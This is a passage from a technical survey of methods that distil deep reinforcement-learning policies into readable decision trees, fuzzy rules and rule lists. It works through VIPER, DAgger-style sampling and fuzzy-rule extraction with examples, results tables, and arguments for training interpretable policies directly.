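The early trees' mistakes are useful because they lead to states just off the teacher's usual path, and later trees learn to recover by training on the teacher's choices in those states. This takes more computing time than episode sampling. On the mountain car, a complete run over all ten tree depths took about 850 seconds on a desktop processor, compared with 85 for episode sampling.

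Engelhardt and colleagues also tried a method that takes less computation, in which they collected states while the network was still training and had the finished network label them. These states were presumably varied, much like those in a replay memory, but the trees did poorly, perhaps because a half-trained network makes different mistakes from a half-trained tree.

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) corrects the recorded data in another way before iterating. It groups similar recorded states into clusters, picks clusters with equal probability, and adds a little random noise to each cluster's center before querying the teacher. A region the teacher visits constantly then counts no more than one it passes through once, and the samples stay close to states that really occur. For a version of the mountain car with continuously adjustable force, the method reduced the controller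 to two rules with the same performance, each containing a formula for the force instead of a fixed action.

### Results with DQN teachers

Three of the tasks in the 2023 experiments had a DQN as the teacher: Acrobot, CartPole-SwingUp and the mountain car. In Acrobot, the controller swings up a two-part arm by turning only the middle joint. In CartPole-SwingUp, it moves a cart to swing up a hanging pole and then balances the pole. The table gives the smallest depth at which an oblique tree solved each task, and the number of adjustable parameters in the iterative tree and in the network. Engelhardt and colleagues set the target return for CartPole-SwingUp themselves.

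| Task | Target return | Depth with EPS | Depth with BB | Depth with ITER | Parameters, tree | Parameters, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −100 | 1 | over 10 | 1 | 9 | 136,710 |
| CartPole-SwingUp | 840 | over 10 | over 10 | 7 | 890 | 534,534 |
| MountainCar | −110 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 134,656 |

Iterative sampling with oblique questions was the only method that solved every task in the study, including those with other kinds of teacher. With CART, iterative sampling still needed a tree three levels deep for the mountain car and failed on CartPole-SwingUp at every depth up to ten.

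Some of the trees are harder to read than their parameter counts suggest. A full tree of depth 7 has 127 questions and 128 leaves, and each question for CartPole-SwingUp uses a weighted sum of five measurements. Such a controller has 600 times fewer parameters than the network, but nobody could understand it at a glance.

Some trees earned higher returns than the networks they were trained to imitate. This happened at depth 1 in Acrobot and depth 4 in the mountain car. The CartPole-SwingUp trees never outperformed their network, though they came close at depth 8. Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that the networks divide the states in needlessly complicated ways, and that a small tree has too few parameters to reproduce them. Selection may also contribute, since the iterative method trains more than a hundred trees at each depth and keeps the one with the highest return. Selecting by return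 suits engineers who want to replace the network better than those who want to explain it.

### The mountain car in five numbers

The smallest mountain car tree asks a single question:

0.3072x − 34.55v ≤ −0.1461

The controller pushes right if the answer is yes and left if it is no. It never chooses to do nothing. Here is the calculation for a car at position −0.5.

| Velocity | Left side of the rule | At most −0.1461? | Action |
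|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (rolling right) | −0.1536 − 0.3455 = −0.499 | Yes | Push right |
| −0.01 (rolling left) | −0.1536 + 0.3455 = 0.192 | No | Push left |

The controller thus pushes the car in the direction it is moving, because velocity has a large weight. Position matters only when the car is slow. At a standstill, the rule pushes right if x is below about −0.476 and left otherwise. At x = 0, on the right-hand slope, it pushes right only if the car is moving right faster than 0.0042. Otherwise it pushes left, which sends the car back for another run-up.

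This tree's return averaged −107.47 over 100 runs. Engelhardt and colleagues also report −104.11 for a one-question tree, while the DQN had −101.22. The rule therefore takes three to six more steps per run than the DQN but still meets the target of −110.

The tree has five parameters: two weights, a threshold and an action for each answer. The network's total of 134,656 includes the older copy that computes training targets, which a finished controller does not need. Without that copy, the network has about 67,000. The gap reflects this task more than networks in general, because the default setting of two hidden layers with 256 units each is far larger than the mountain car requires.

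### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a mistake

The iterative method closely resembles DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), an imitation method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. In DAgger, too, the student performs the task, the teacher labels the states the student reaches, and the student retrains on all the data collected so far. DAgger remains a common choice. For example, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to learn a decision tree as the first step toward plain-language explanations.

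DAgger treats every wrong choice alike, even though a DQN also provides Q-values, which indicate how much a wrong choice costs. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use this information in an algorithm called VIPER. They wanted trees small enough for formal proofs about their behavior. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Perform the task several times, with the teacher in control in the first round and the latest tree in every later round.
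2. Label each visited state with the teacher's action and add it to the record.
3. Draw a new training set from the record, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to this training set with CART.
5. Repeat, and at the end keep the tree that performs best in a separate test.

The weight of a state s is

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the value of the state when the teacher acts. For a DQN, this is the highest Q-value in that state, so the weight is the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions.

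In one invented state with two actions, the Q-values are 10 and 9.9, so the choice hardly matters and the weight is 0.1. In another, they are 10 and 0, so the choice is critical and the weight is 10. If the record holds 1,000 states of the first kind and 10 of the second, each kind has a total weight of 100. The critical states make up 1 percent of the record but about half of the new training set, so CART will now use questions to get them right.

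#### What the theory guarantees

The reasoning for the weights starts from an exact relationship between loss and return. If the loss in a state is V(s) − Q(s, a), where a is the action the student takes, then the average loss over the states the student visits, multiplied by the number of steps T, equals the teacher's return minus the student's. The share of wrong choices has no such relationship to the return.

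From this, Bastani and colleagues derive a performance bound for Q-DAgger, the general method behind VIPER. Leaving out a small term that barely depends on T, it guarantees

student's return ≥ teacher's return − Tε

where ε is the average training error, with each error multiplied by the weight of its state. The older bound for DAgger is

student's return ≥ teacher's return − uTε

where ε counts all errors equally and u is the most that any single wrong action can cost.

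Suppose a pole-balancing run lasts 200 steps, each worth one point, and the student errs in 1 percent of states. One mistake can drop the pole and lose up to 200 points, so u = 200. DAgger's bound on the loss is then 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400 points, which guarantees nothing because only 200 are available. The newer bound also depends on where the errors occur. If they all occur in states where the worst action loses half a point, ε is 0.005 and the student loses at most about one point. The newer bound is no better than DAgger's if all the errors occur when the pole is about to fall.

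The proof does not cover VIPER because it requires a convex loss, one without false low points where a search could get stuck, and the loss for decision trees is not convex. VIPER uses the weights from Q-DAgger as a rule of thumb, and the evidence for them comes from experiments.

#### When fewer errors make a worse policy

Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to illustrate the problem with counting errors. With example numbers, a run starts in the middle and lasts up to 30 steps. Stepping down just before the left end leads to a reward of 30. The right end gives a reward of 29.5, and there are no other rewards. The teacher walks left and steps down at the correct place.

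A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at that one place, so it misses the exit and earns 0. One that always walks right earns 29.5, even though it differs from the teacher at nearly every step. Counting errors ranks the first student higher. The average loss per step gives the correct order, with 30/30 = 1 for always walking left and 0.5/30 ≈ 0.017 for always walking right.

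However, VIPER's own weights would not solve this example. In the corridor, a step in a direction that isn't open ends the run with no reward, so the worst action lowers the return by 30 in every state between the two ends. These states all have the same weight, and resampling doesn't change how the two students rank. VIPER computes the weight from the worst possible action, whichever wrong action the tree chooses. With Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 0, choosing the second-best action counts as heavily as choosing the disastrous one.

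*The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) avoids this by multiplying the value lost through the tree's chosen action by how often the state occurs. The paper fits trees to the best policy for lowering the quality of a language-model service when demand is high. That policy is solved exactly, so its values are reliable. A DQN's values are estimates, and they may be least accurate for bad actions, which a well-trained controller rarely tries.

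#### Tree sizes in Pong

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the Atari game Pong with a DQN that always won 21 to 0. The network used screen images as input, while the trees used seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball. The table shows the number of nodes (questions and leaves) in the smallest tree that reached a given average score.

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
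| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's trees are 4 to 27 times smaller. The tree with a perfect score still has 385 leaves, which amount to 385 rules. A tree with 64 rules scores 20, one point less.

### What a small tree cannot copy

In later comparisons, small trees trained by imitation did not match their teachers on some tasks. In *DiPRL* (2026), VIPER matched its teacher at balancing a pole, but it scored 164 in the lunar lander task, where the teacher scored 283. In DoorKey, where the controller has to find a key and open a door, VIPER scored 0.55 against the teacher's 0.97.

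Vos and Verwer gave VIPER a perfect teacher for 13 small tasks and limited its trees to three levels. They also computed trees of the same size by directly maximizing the return, with up to two hours for each task. These trees did better than VIPER's on eight tasks, equally well on three and worse on two.

The clearest case is a frozen lake, a 12 × 12 grid with holes in the ice, where the controller sometimes slips sideways. VIPER scored 0.19 and the directly optimized tree scored 0.68. The teacher often crossed the right-hand part of the grid by a complicated route, and VIPER used some of its tree's eight leaves to copy the teacher's moves there. But eight leaves were too few to follow the whole route, and the tree never reached the right-hand part. On the left, where it did go, it had too few leaves to steer around the holes.

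*SPOT* (2025) describes this as an imitation gap, in which the best small tree may behave quite differently from the best policy overall, so copying that policy can be counterproductive. This is a strong argument for optimizing the tree directly when the goal is to replace the network. However, Vos and Verwer's method needs a complete description of the task, including the probability of every outcome, and it ran out of time on 6 of the 13 tasks. Engelhardt and colleagues, who had only simulators, found no way to train good trees without a teacher. Direct optimization also doesn't help when the goal is to explain the network, because the resulting tree is not based on the network's choices.

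### Newer uses of the teacher's values

VIPER suits DQNs particularly well because it needs Q-values, which a DQN outputs. Controllers trained with PPO output a probability for each action, so *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) instead uses the gap between the scores of the two most likely actions. This gap measures the teacher's confidence in its choice, which may differ from how much reward a mistake would lose.

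Some methods have a separate network, the critic, that estimates the value of actions. In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) use the critic to decide where the surrogate needs more detail. Their surrogate divides the states into regions, each with a simple linear formula for the action. Each state belongs to the region with the nearest center. The algorithm starts with one region and fits its formula to the teacher's recorded choices. It then uses the critic to estimate the value of the formula's actions, places new centers among the states with the lowest values, and refits all the formulas.

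This produced much smaller surrogates than placing new centers at random. The lunar lander needed 56 regions rather than 152, and a two-legged walking robot needed 117 rather than 364. Returns were slightly lower for the lander (155 against 161) but higher for the robot (226 against 195), whose teacher reached 313. One weakness is that the algorithm searches for low values rather than large losses relative to the teacher. A lander that is about to crash has a low value whatever the controller does, so extra regions there may achieve little. VIPER's weight would be small in such a state, because all actions are about equally bad. Deproost and colleagues tested only teachers with continuous actions, but a DQN could serve as its own critic.

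VIPER and the iterative method both require letting unfinished trees perform the task, which is harmless in a simulator. A hospital could query a sepsis network about any patient in its records, but it could not let a half-trained tree treat patients to see which states result. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) proposes a method that needs only a fixed record, provided it includes the Q-values of all actions at each step. The method fits a linear policy rather than a tree, and rewards it both for matching the teacher and for choosing actions with a high advantage, which is the Q-value minus the value of the state.

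They tried this with two DQN teachers. On a mountain car with 50 levels of force, imitation alone was enough, since small errors did little harm there. On a pole-balancing task with 100 actions, adding the advantage gave higher and steadier returns. Dispoto and colleagues had designed that task so that several actions produce the same push. Actions with the same effect have the same advantage, but imitation alone still penalizes the surrogate for picking a different one from the teacher's.

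## Fuzzy rules, and rules that allow several good actions

Each leaf of a decision tree gives a single action and omits the network's scores for the actions. Two other kinds of rules keep more of what the network has learned. Fuzzy rules approximate the scores and let them change gradually between states. Methods for extracting set-valued rules use the scores to identify actions nearly as good as the best one, then pick whichever makes the rule list shorter.

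### Why sharp thresholds suit smooth control badly

Suppose the mountain car had an engine with adjustable force, from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and a good controller increased the force steadily with the car's velocity. A tree can only approximate this in steps, because each leaf holds one constant force. To stay within 0.1 of the right force everywhere, the tree needs 10 leaves, and to stay within 0.01 it needs 100. The force also jumps at every threshold, so a tiny measurement error can change it abruptly. *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules* (Araballi, Khan and Mohan, 2026) argues that trees for such tasks are often either too deep to read or too shallow to be accurate.

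The argument is weaker for a DQN, which picks from a short list of actions, so its own behavior changes abruptly. But its Q-values change gradually, and the chosen action switches where two of them cross. A surrogate that imitates the Q-values can be smooth and still switch actions in about the right place.

Trees can also work for continuous control if they have the right inputs. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) gave a shallow tree an extra input based on the physics of a pendulum. The tree performed as well as its teacher, a network that outputs continuous actions.

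### Fuzzy sets and fuzzy rules

An ordinary set either contains a value or does not. In a fuzzy set, every value has a degree of membership between 0 and 1. A car with a velocity of 0.01 might belong to the set "rolling right" with a membership of 0.64 and to "rolling left" with 0.17. These are not probabilities, and they need not add up to 1. A common choice for the membership of a value x is a bell curve,

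A(x) = exp(−((x − μ)/σ)²)

where μ is the center of the set, at which membership is 1, and σ is its width.

A fuzzy rule uses such sets as conditions. Here are two invented rules for the car with the adjustable engine:

- IF the car is rolling left, THEN the force is −1.
- IF the car is rolling right, THEN the force is 1.

Both rules apply at once, each to the degree that its condition holds. The controller takes the average of their outputs, weighted by membership. With centers at −0.03 and 0.03 and a width of 0.03 for both sets, the calculation for a velocity of 0.01 is

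(0.17 × (−1) + 0.64 × 1) / (0.17 + 0.64) = 0.58

| Velocity | "Rolling left" | "Rolling right" | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.64 | 0.17 | −0.58 |
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Two fuzzy rules can produce a smooth curve that a tree would need many leaves to approximate. If a rule has several conditions, the controller usually multiplies their memberships, so conditions that hold to degrees of 0.64 and 0.5 activate the rule to a degree of 0.32.

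### Copying a DQN's scores with two to six rules

Gevaert and colleagues extract fuzzy rules from a DQN. The THEN part of each rule is a list of scores, one per action. The controller blends the lists from all rules and takes the action with the highest blended score. The method has five steps:

1. Let the teacher perform the task, and record each state together with its Q-values.
2. Sort these records into as many clusters as there should be rules, and turn each cluster into a first version of a rule.
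3. Let the fuzzy controller perform the task, with an occasional random action, and have the teacher compute the Q-values in every state it visits.
4. Adjust the rules by gradient descent until their preferences among the actions resemble the teacher's.
5. Merge fuzzy sets that are nearly identical, and delete conditions that hardly matter.

The second step centers a rule's fuzzy sets on the average state in its cluster, sets their widths from the spread of the states, and takes the rule's scores from the average Q-values. The third step uses the same idea as DAgger and the iterative trees.

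The membership formula in the paper lacks the square, which is almost certainly a misprint. Without it, a value one width below the center would have a membership of about 2.7, above the maximum of 1. The square appears in the paper's algorithm for merging sets. The standard Gaussian curve also divides the exponent by 2, which only changes the scale of σ.

#### Matching preferences instead of scores

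Gevaert and colleagues do not ask the rules to reproduce the Q-values exactly. They first convert the teacher's Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

pₐ = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The sum runs over all actions b, and τ is a setting called the temperature. At a low temperature, small differences between Q-values become large differences between shares. The table applies the formula to the invented Q-values for the car at position −0.5.

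| | Push left | Do nothing | Push right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | −64.5 | −63.8 | −63.4 |
| Share at τ = 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Share at τ = 0.1 | 0.00002 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

At a temperature of 1, a surrogate would learn that pushing right is only somewhat better than doing nothing. Gevaert and colleagues use 0.1, which makes the preference for the best action much clearer.

The training loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of shares is from another:

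Σ pₐ ln(pₐ/qₐ)

Here qₐ are the surrogate's shares. If they were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 in this state, the loss would be about 0.29, and it would fall to 0 if they matched the teacher's. The loss depends only on the differences between the surrogate's scores, so adding 100 to all of them would not change it. The paper's formula also applies the low temperature only to the teacher, which makes the gaps between the surrogate's scores about ten times as large as the teacher's. The numbers in the rules therefore show how strongly the surrogate prefers each action, not how much future reward it expects.

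#### Making the rules shorter

Each condition has an importance weight w between 0 and 1, and the controller raises the membership to the power of w before multiplying. A membership of 0.2 stays at 0.2 if w is 1 but becomes 0.89 if w is 0.07, so the condition has little effect, and at w = 0 it has none. A penalty in the training loss pushes the weights down, and the algorithm then deletes every condition with a weight below 0.01.

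A second penalty encourages sets with similar centers to have similar widths. After training, the algorithm merges two sets for the same input if the area they share is more than 95 percent of the area they cover together. The merged set takes the average of their centers and widths. Without this step, the rules would contain several versions of "fast" that a reader could not tell apart.

#### Results on three tasks

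The teachers were DQNs with 64 hidden units, and Gevaert and colleagues repeated the extraction 50 times for each task.

| Task | Inputs | Rules | Return compared with the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 2 | Nearly the same, after about 10 training runs |
| MountainCar | 2 | 2 | Nearly the same, after about 5 training runs |
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 | The same in about half of the repetitions |
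| LunarLander | 8 | 6 | The same more consistently |

Two rules are the minimum, because a single rule would always choose the same action. The teacher was essential, since fuzzy controllers of the same kind failed on all three tasks when they learned directly from rewards. However, *On-Policy Optimization of ANFIS Policies Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes training such controllers with PPO to avoid the instability of Q-learning.

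In CartPole, where the controller balances a pole on a cart, the algorithm removed the cart's velocity from the rules. One of the two rules gives the cart's position and the pole's angle a weight of 0.07 each and the velocity of the pole's tip a weight of 1, so a reader can see that the controller reacts almost entirely to how fast the pole is tipping.

The lander's rules are harder to summarize, as Gevaert and colleagues acknowledge, though vertical speed and rotation clearly matter most. The rules also leave out two of the eight inputs, which record whether each leg is touching the ground, because these are always 0 or 1 and bell curves fit them badly. The teacher receives both inputs, so the rules cannot describe anything it does in response to touching down.

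#### Reading the two mountain car rules

The mountain car's rules depend only on velocity, whereas the one-question tree in the previous section also depended slightly on position. One of the extracted rule sets has the following scores.

| Condition | Push left | Do nothing | Push right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is rolling left | 4.61 | 0.47 | −9.53 |
| The car is rolling right | −0.42 | −0.50 | 2.62 |

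The rules seem to make the controller push in the direction of motion. It never chooses "do nothing", because both rules, and every blend of them, give that action a lower score than "push left".

Near a standstill, the controller can push against the car's motion, contrary to the obvious reading of the rules. The first rule scores left 14.14 points above right, while the second scores right only 3.04 points above left. The controller therefore pushes right only if the second rule is at least 14.14/3.04 = 4.7 times as active as the first. With the invented fuzzy sets from above, a car rolling right at a velocity of 0.01 activates the second rule only 3.8 times as strongly. The blended scores are then 0.63 for left, −0.30 for nothing and 0.09 for right, so the controller pushes left. It would switch to pushing right at a velocity of about 0.0115.

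A tree shows the threshold at which the action changes, but a reader of fuzzy rules has to calculate it. This is manageable with two rules and one input, but hardly anyone could do it by hand with six rules and six inputs.

### Fuzzy rules for driving

Researchers at the carmaker Ford had applied a similar idea to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a suitable distance behind the one in front. *Interpreting Data of Reinforcement Learning Agent Controller* (Nageshrao, Jales Costa and Filev, 2020), a patent application first filed in 2019, describes a network that sets the car's acceleration based on the distance to the car in front, the relative speed and the previous acceleration. This teacher network is not a DQN, because its output is a continuous number.

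Their surrogate is a Takagi-Sugeno system, in which the THEN part of each rule is a linear formula. The algorithm grouped the recorded states into eight clusters and fitted one formula to each. With all inputs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the first rule is roughly: IF the distance d is near 0.40, the relative speed v is near 0.46 and the previous acceleration a is near 0.60, THEN the acceleration is

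7.36d − 9.73v + 1.68a

The number before d is positive in this rule, as a driver would expect, since a larger gap leaves room to speed up. In three of the eight rules, however, it is negative. Neighboring rules overlap and the controller blends them, so a negative number does not necessarily mean that the car slows down as the gap grows. An engineer who checked the rules one at a time could therefore easily raise a false alarm, or miss a fault that arises only when the rules are blended.

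In a later Ford project, described in *Explaining Deep Learning Models Through Rule-Based Approximation and Visualization*, Soares, Angelov and colleagues extracted rules from a Double DQN, an extension of the DQN that reduces overestimation of Q-values. The network drove a simulated car on a highway by choosing among eight actions, such as accelerating, braking hard or changing lanes. Each rule compares the current traffic with typical recorded situations, called prototypes: IF the situation resembles prototype 1 OR prototype 2 OR …, THEN change to the left lane.

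The full set of 4,443 prototypes agreed with the network in 98.9 percent of the test states. After merging neighboring prototypes with the same action, Soares and colleagues had 81 left, which agreed in 97.9 percent. An ordinary decision tree reached 97.0 percent.

These figures make all the methods look better than they are, because the network chose "maintain speed and lane" in about 85 percent of the recorded states, and a single rule that always gave this answer would score just as high. The results for rarer actions are more informative. The merged prototypes recognized only 81 percent of the states in which the network braked hard, compared with 94 percent for the full set and 82 percent for the tree. Merging made the rules much shorter, but it reduced accuracy most for hard braking, where a mistake could cause a crash.

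### A fuzzy lander with four rules

Araballi and colleagues applied Takagi-Sugeno rules to a lunar lander with continuously adjustable engines. They recorded 5,000 choices by a teacher trained with PPO, grouped the states into clusters and fitted linear formulas for the two engine settings in each cluster. They also compared bell curves with triangular fuzzy sets, whose membership drops to exactly 0 at a certain distance from the center. With triangular sets, most rules are completely inactive in any given state, so a reader can ignore them.

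With 16 rules, the triangular version had a fidelity of 81.5 percent, compared with 60.1 percent for a tree with 16 leaves. The comparison favors the fuzzy rules because each rule contains 18 numbers and each leaf only two. A leaf has one number for each engine, while a fuzzy rule has a formula for each engine with eight weights and a constant.

Fewer rules gave a closer match, with fidelity of 95.8 percent for eight rules and 97.8 percent for four. Araballi and colleagues suggest that the teacher has only a few modes of behavior, and that 16 rules divide them up arbitrarily. Another possibility is that the teacher's choices are close to linear in the states it visits, so a few broad formulas capture them well. A small neural network trained on the same data reached only 96.8 percent.

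To judge the rules as explanations, the paper introduces three measures and borrows a fourth:

- *Rule activation density* indicates whether one rule dominates. It is the sum of the squared shares of activation, so it equals 1 if a single rule is active and 1/16 if 16 rules are equally active.
- *Set coverage* is the average of the highest membership that any rule offers for each input. A low value means that some states lie far from all the fuzzy sets.
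- *Action granularity* is the variance of the constants in the formulas, and it is low if all the rules recommend much the same action.
- *Dynamic time warping* compares whole runs of the teacher and the surrogate, and tolerates small shifts in timing.

With 16 rules, the triangular sets had a higher density than the bell curves (0.81 against 0.72) and slightly lower coverage (0.93 against 0.97), at almost the same fidelity. The bell-curve rules' runs stayed closest to the teacher's, at a distance of 0.87, followed by the triangular rules' at 1.05 and the tree's at 1.32.

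The density measure needs care. In one example state, two rules have activations of about 0.7 and 0.28, or shares of 0.71 and 0.29. The density should therefore be 0.71² + 0.29² ≈ 0.59, but the paper gives 0.89. None of the four measures involves a human reader.

A person can easily misread the printed rules. One rule sets the side engine to 0.71, which the explanation describes as a strong correction to the right. Another sets it to −1.74, which the explanation also describes as a correction to the right. Opposite signs can't both mean "right", and −1.74 is outside the engine's range of −1 to 1. The printed rules also give one fixed pair of engine settings instead of the linear formulas, so they are simpler than the surrogate that achieved the reported fidelity.

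### When two actions are equally good

Fuzzy rules imitate the network's preferences in detail, including some detail that is not worth imitating. When two actions have nearly the same value, the network's choice between them may alternate across neighboring states for no important reason. A tree or rule list that copies every choice then needs extra rules for differences that hardly affect the return.

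*Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by labeling each state with a set of acceptable actions. An action belongs to the set if the teacher gives it at least 90 percent of the probability it gives the most likely action. A rule counts as correct if it names any action in the set.

Take four invented states, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, in which the controller can move up or right. (Other actions account for the remaining probability.)

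| State | Up | Right | Teacher's pick | Acceptable actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | Right | Up, right |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | Up | Up, right |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.85 | Right | Right |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Up | Up |

Copying the teacher's choice in every state takes at least three rules: IF the state is 1, THEN right; IF it is 3, THEN right; otherwise up. If the rules may choose any acceptable action, two are enough: IF the state is at most 3, THEN right; otherwise up. The shorter list differs from the teacher only in state 2, where choosing right instead of up hardly matters.

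#### How the algorithm finds the rules

Coppens and colleagues adapted CN2, an algorithm from 1989 that builds an ordered list one rule at a time. The controller goes through the list from the top and obeys the first rule whose conditions hold. CN2 looks for rules that cover many states and are usually right. It scores each candidate by

(Ê/E) × (P̂/Ê − P/E)

where E is the number of states and Ê is the number that the rule covers. P is the number of states in which the rule's action is acceptable, and P̂ is the number of these that the rule covers.

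In the example, the rule "IF the state is at most 3, THEN right" covers three of the four states, and moving right is acceptable in all three. Its score is 3/4 × (3/3 − 3/4) = 0.19. The narrower rule "IF the state is 1, THEN right" scores 1/4 × (1/1 − 3/4) = 0.06, so the algorithm ranks the broad rule higher. If only the actions the teacher chose counted as correct, both rules would score 0.125.

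The teacher in this work used Bootstrapped Dual Policy Iteration rather than a plain DQN. This method trains several critics that estimate values and a separate actor that outputs a probability for each action. Coppens and colleagues suggest that the 90 percent threshold could also be applied directly to Q-values, but this fails when they are negative. In the mountain car example, the best action has a Q-value of −63.4, and 90 percent of that is −57.06, which is higher than the value of any action.

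Their other suggestion, converting the Q-values into probabilities first, does work. At a temperature of 1, an action is then acceptable if its Q-value is within about 0.105 of the highest. However, a controller that gave up 0.105 at each of 100 steps would lose about 10 points in total, or 10 extra steps in the mountain car.

#### From two rules to seven

The first test used a grid of 20 × 20 cells with the goal in the top right corner and a patch of mud near the center. The controller loses 1 point for each step and 10 for entering the mud. In most cells, moving up and moving right are equally good. Coppens and colleagues obtained two rules, which send the controller to the right-hand edge and then up. The rules summarize the policy well, except that they lead straight through the mud.

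A refinement step, described below, replaced the first rule with six more specific ones that avoid the mud. The resulting list of seven performs optimally, but it is easy to misread because each rule applies only to cases not covered by the rules above it. For example, the rule "IF X ≤ 18 AND Y = 11, THEN up" applies to a single cell, even though its conditions match almost an entire row. Earlier rules already cover every column except X = 9.

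#### Ten rules for Mario

The main test was a level of a Super Mario game in which the controller collects red coins and avoids green and blue ones. The teacher received the contents of 100 squares around Mario, encoded as 2,400 zeros and ones, and chose among six actions. Coppens and colleagues recorded 50 runs. To keep the rules readable, they used only the squares above and ahead of Mario and excluded conditions of the form "is not a brick". The algorithm produced ten rules, in which the pairs of numbers are coordinates relative to Mario.

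| Rule | Conditions | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 5), (0, 5) and (0, 1) are empty | Jump |
| 2 | (1, 5) is a brick and (1, 0) is a red coin | Move right |
| 3 | (1, 5) is a brick and (2, 4) is a red coin | Move right |
| 4 | (4, 2) and (0, 4) are empty | Jump |
| 5 | (4, 5) and (3, 3) are empty | Jump |
| 6 | (3, 5) is a brick | Jump |
| 7 | (2, 2) is a brick | Jump |
| 8 | (0, 2) and (0, 1) are empty | Move right |
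| 9 | (0, 5) is empty | Jump |
| 10 | Any other state | Jump |

Some of the rules make sense, such as moving toward red coins. Rule 9 is unnecessary, because rule 10 would make Mario jump anyway. The more serious problem is that seven of the ten rules make Mario jump. Jumping is most often the best action, so these rules match many of the teacher's choices, but Mario has to move right to finish the level. When the rules controlled the game, their return was poor.

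To address this, the refinement step has the teacher play another run while the algorithm checks which rule would have applied in each state and which action that rule would have given. If the action differs from the teacher's, the algorithm adds the state to a training set for that rule, along with some states that the rule got right. It then runs CN2 again on each set, starting from the original rule. The old rules remain as a summary, and the new ones appear beneath them as exceptions and details.

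Rule 4, for example, gained a more specific version in which Mario moves right instead of jumping. It has seven conditions, including that the square at (1, 2) is not a red coin, a blue coin, or an impassable border. Over 50 runs, the refined list had a return similar to the teacher's. Reaching that return required the "is not" conditions that Coppens and colleagues had left out of the first list to make it easier to read.

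The refinement is meant to correct the mistakes that affect the return, but it collects every disagreement between the rules and the teacher along the teacher's path, without measuring how much each one lowers the return. Because the teacher controls the game throughout, the procedure also misses states that only the rules' mistakes would lead to.

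## The case for other remedies

Some researchers argue that engineers should train a readable policy from the start, so that there is no opaque network to explain. Others would keep the network and explain its internal computation or individual decisions, instead of fitting rules to its choices.

### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her argument concerns simple models that imitate a black box, as extracted rules do when the network still chooses the actions. A simple model that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, so if the black box is still needed, the explanation is wrong somewhere. If the two agree 90 percent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a user who can't tell which one has little reason to trust any of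 them.

Rudin's other objection would hold even if an imitation matched the original model's every output, because it could reach those outputs from different inputs. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again usually rely on age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data she has seen. An imitation could predict such a model's outputs fairly well with a rule about race. A judge who read that rule would wrongly conclude that the model used race. Rudin prefers to call such imitations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

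Her main argument only counts against keeping the network in control, so people who replace the network with rules can accept it. The argument is also weaker for a DQN than for a model whose exact output matters, because the rules only have to match the network's highest-scoring action, and even a complicated network may have simple boundaries between its actions. The race example is harder to answer, since higher fidelity would not help.

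### Does a readable policy perform worse?

Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes perform better, at least for data with meaningful variables, though this is the usual reason for keeping them. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict rearrest, needs more than 130 inputs. A list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offenses is equally accurate. Long forms also lead to more mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 percent of the entries on a 130-entry form, independently of each other, 73 percent of the forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one error. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, Rudin found that the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent. Being able to read the models helped more, because it exposed faults in the data.

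These are prediction tasks with fixed data, and the evidence from reinforcement learning is more mixed. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate large networks. The policies were linear formulas, ordinary trees, oblique trees and small networks. They rewrote each policy as a step-by-step program and measured the program's size and how long it took to compute an action, so that they could compare the policies' readability without human readers.

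The policy with the best balance of readability and return was a small network in the lunar lander task and a tree in Pong. In Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 numbers in its state, no policy reached the target score. Because the small networks also failed, the result suggests a limit on small policies in general rather than on rules in particular. Every policy in the study imitated a teacher, so the study doesn't show what direct training could achieve.

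Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin showed in 2022 that a small oblique tree can always solve a maze with continuous positions perfectly, and concluded that mazes need not involve a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Kohler and colleagues also question this conclusion, because it assumes that people can read the tree, which the proof does not establish.

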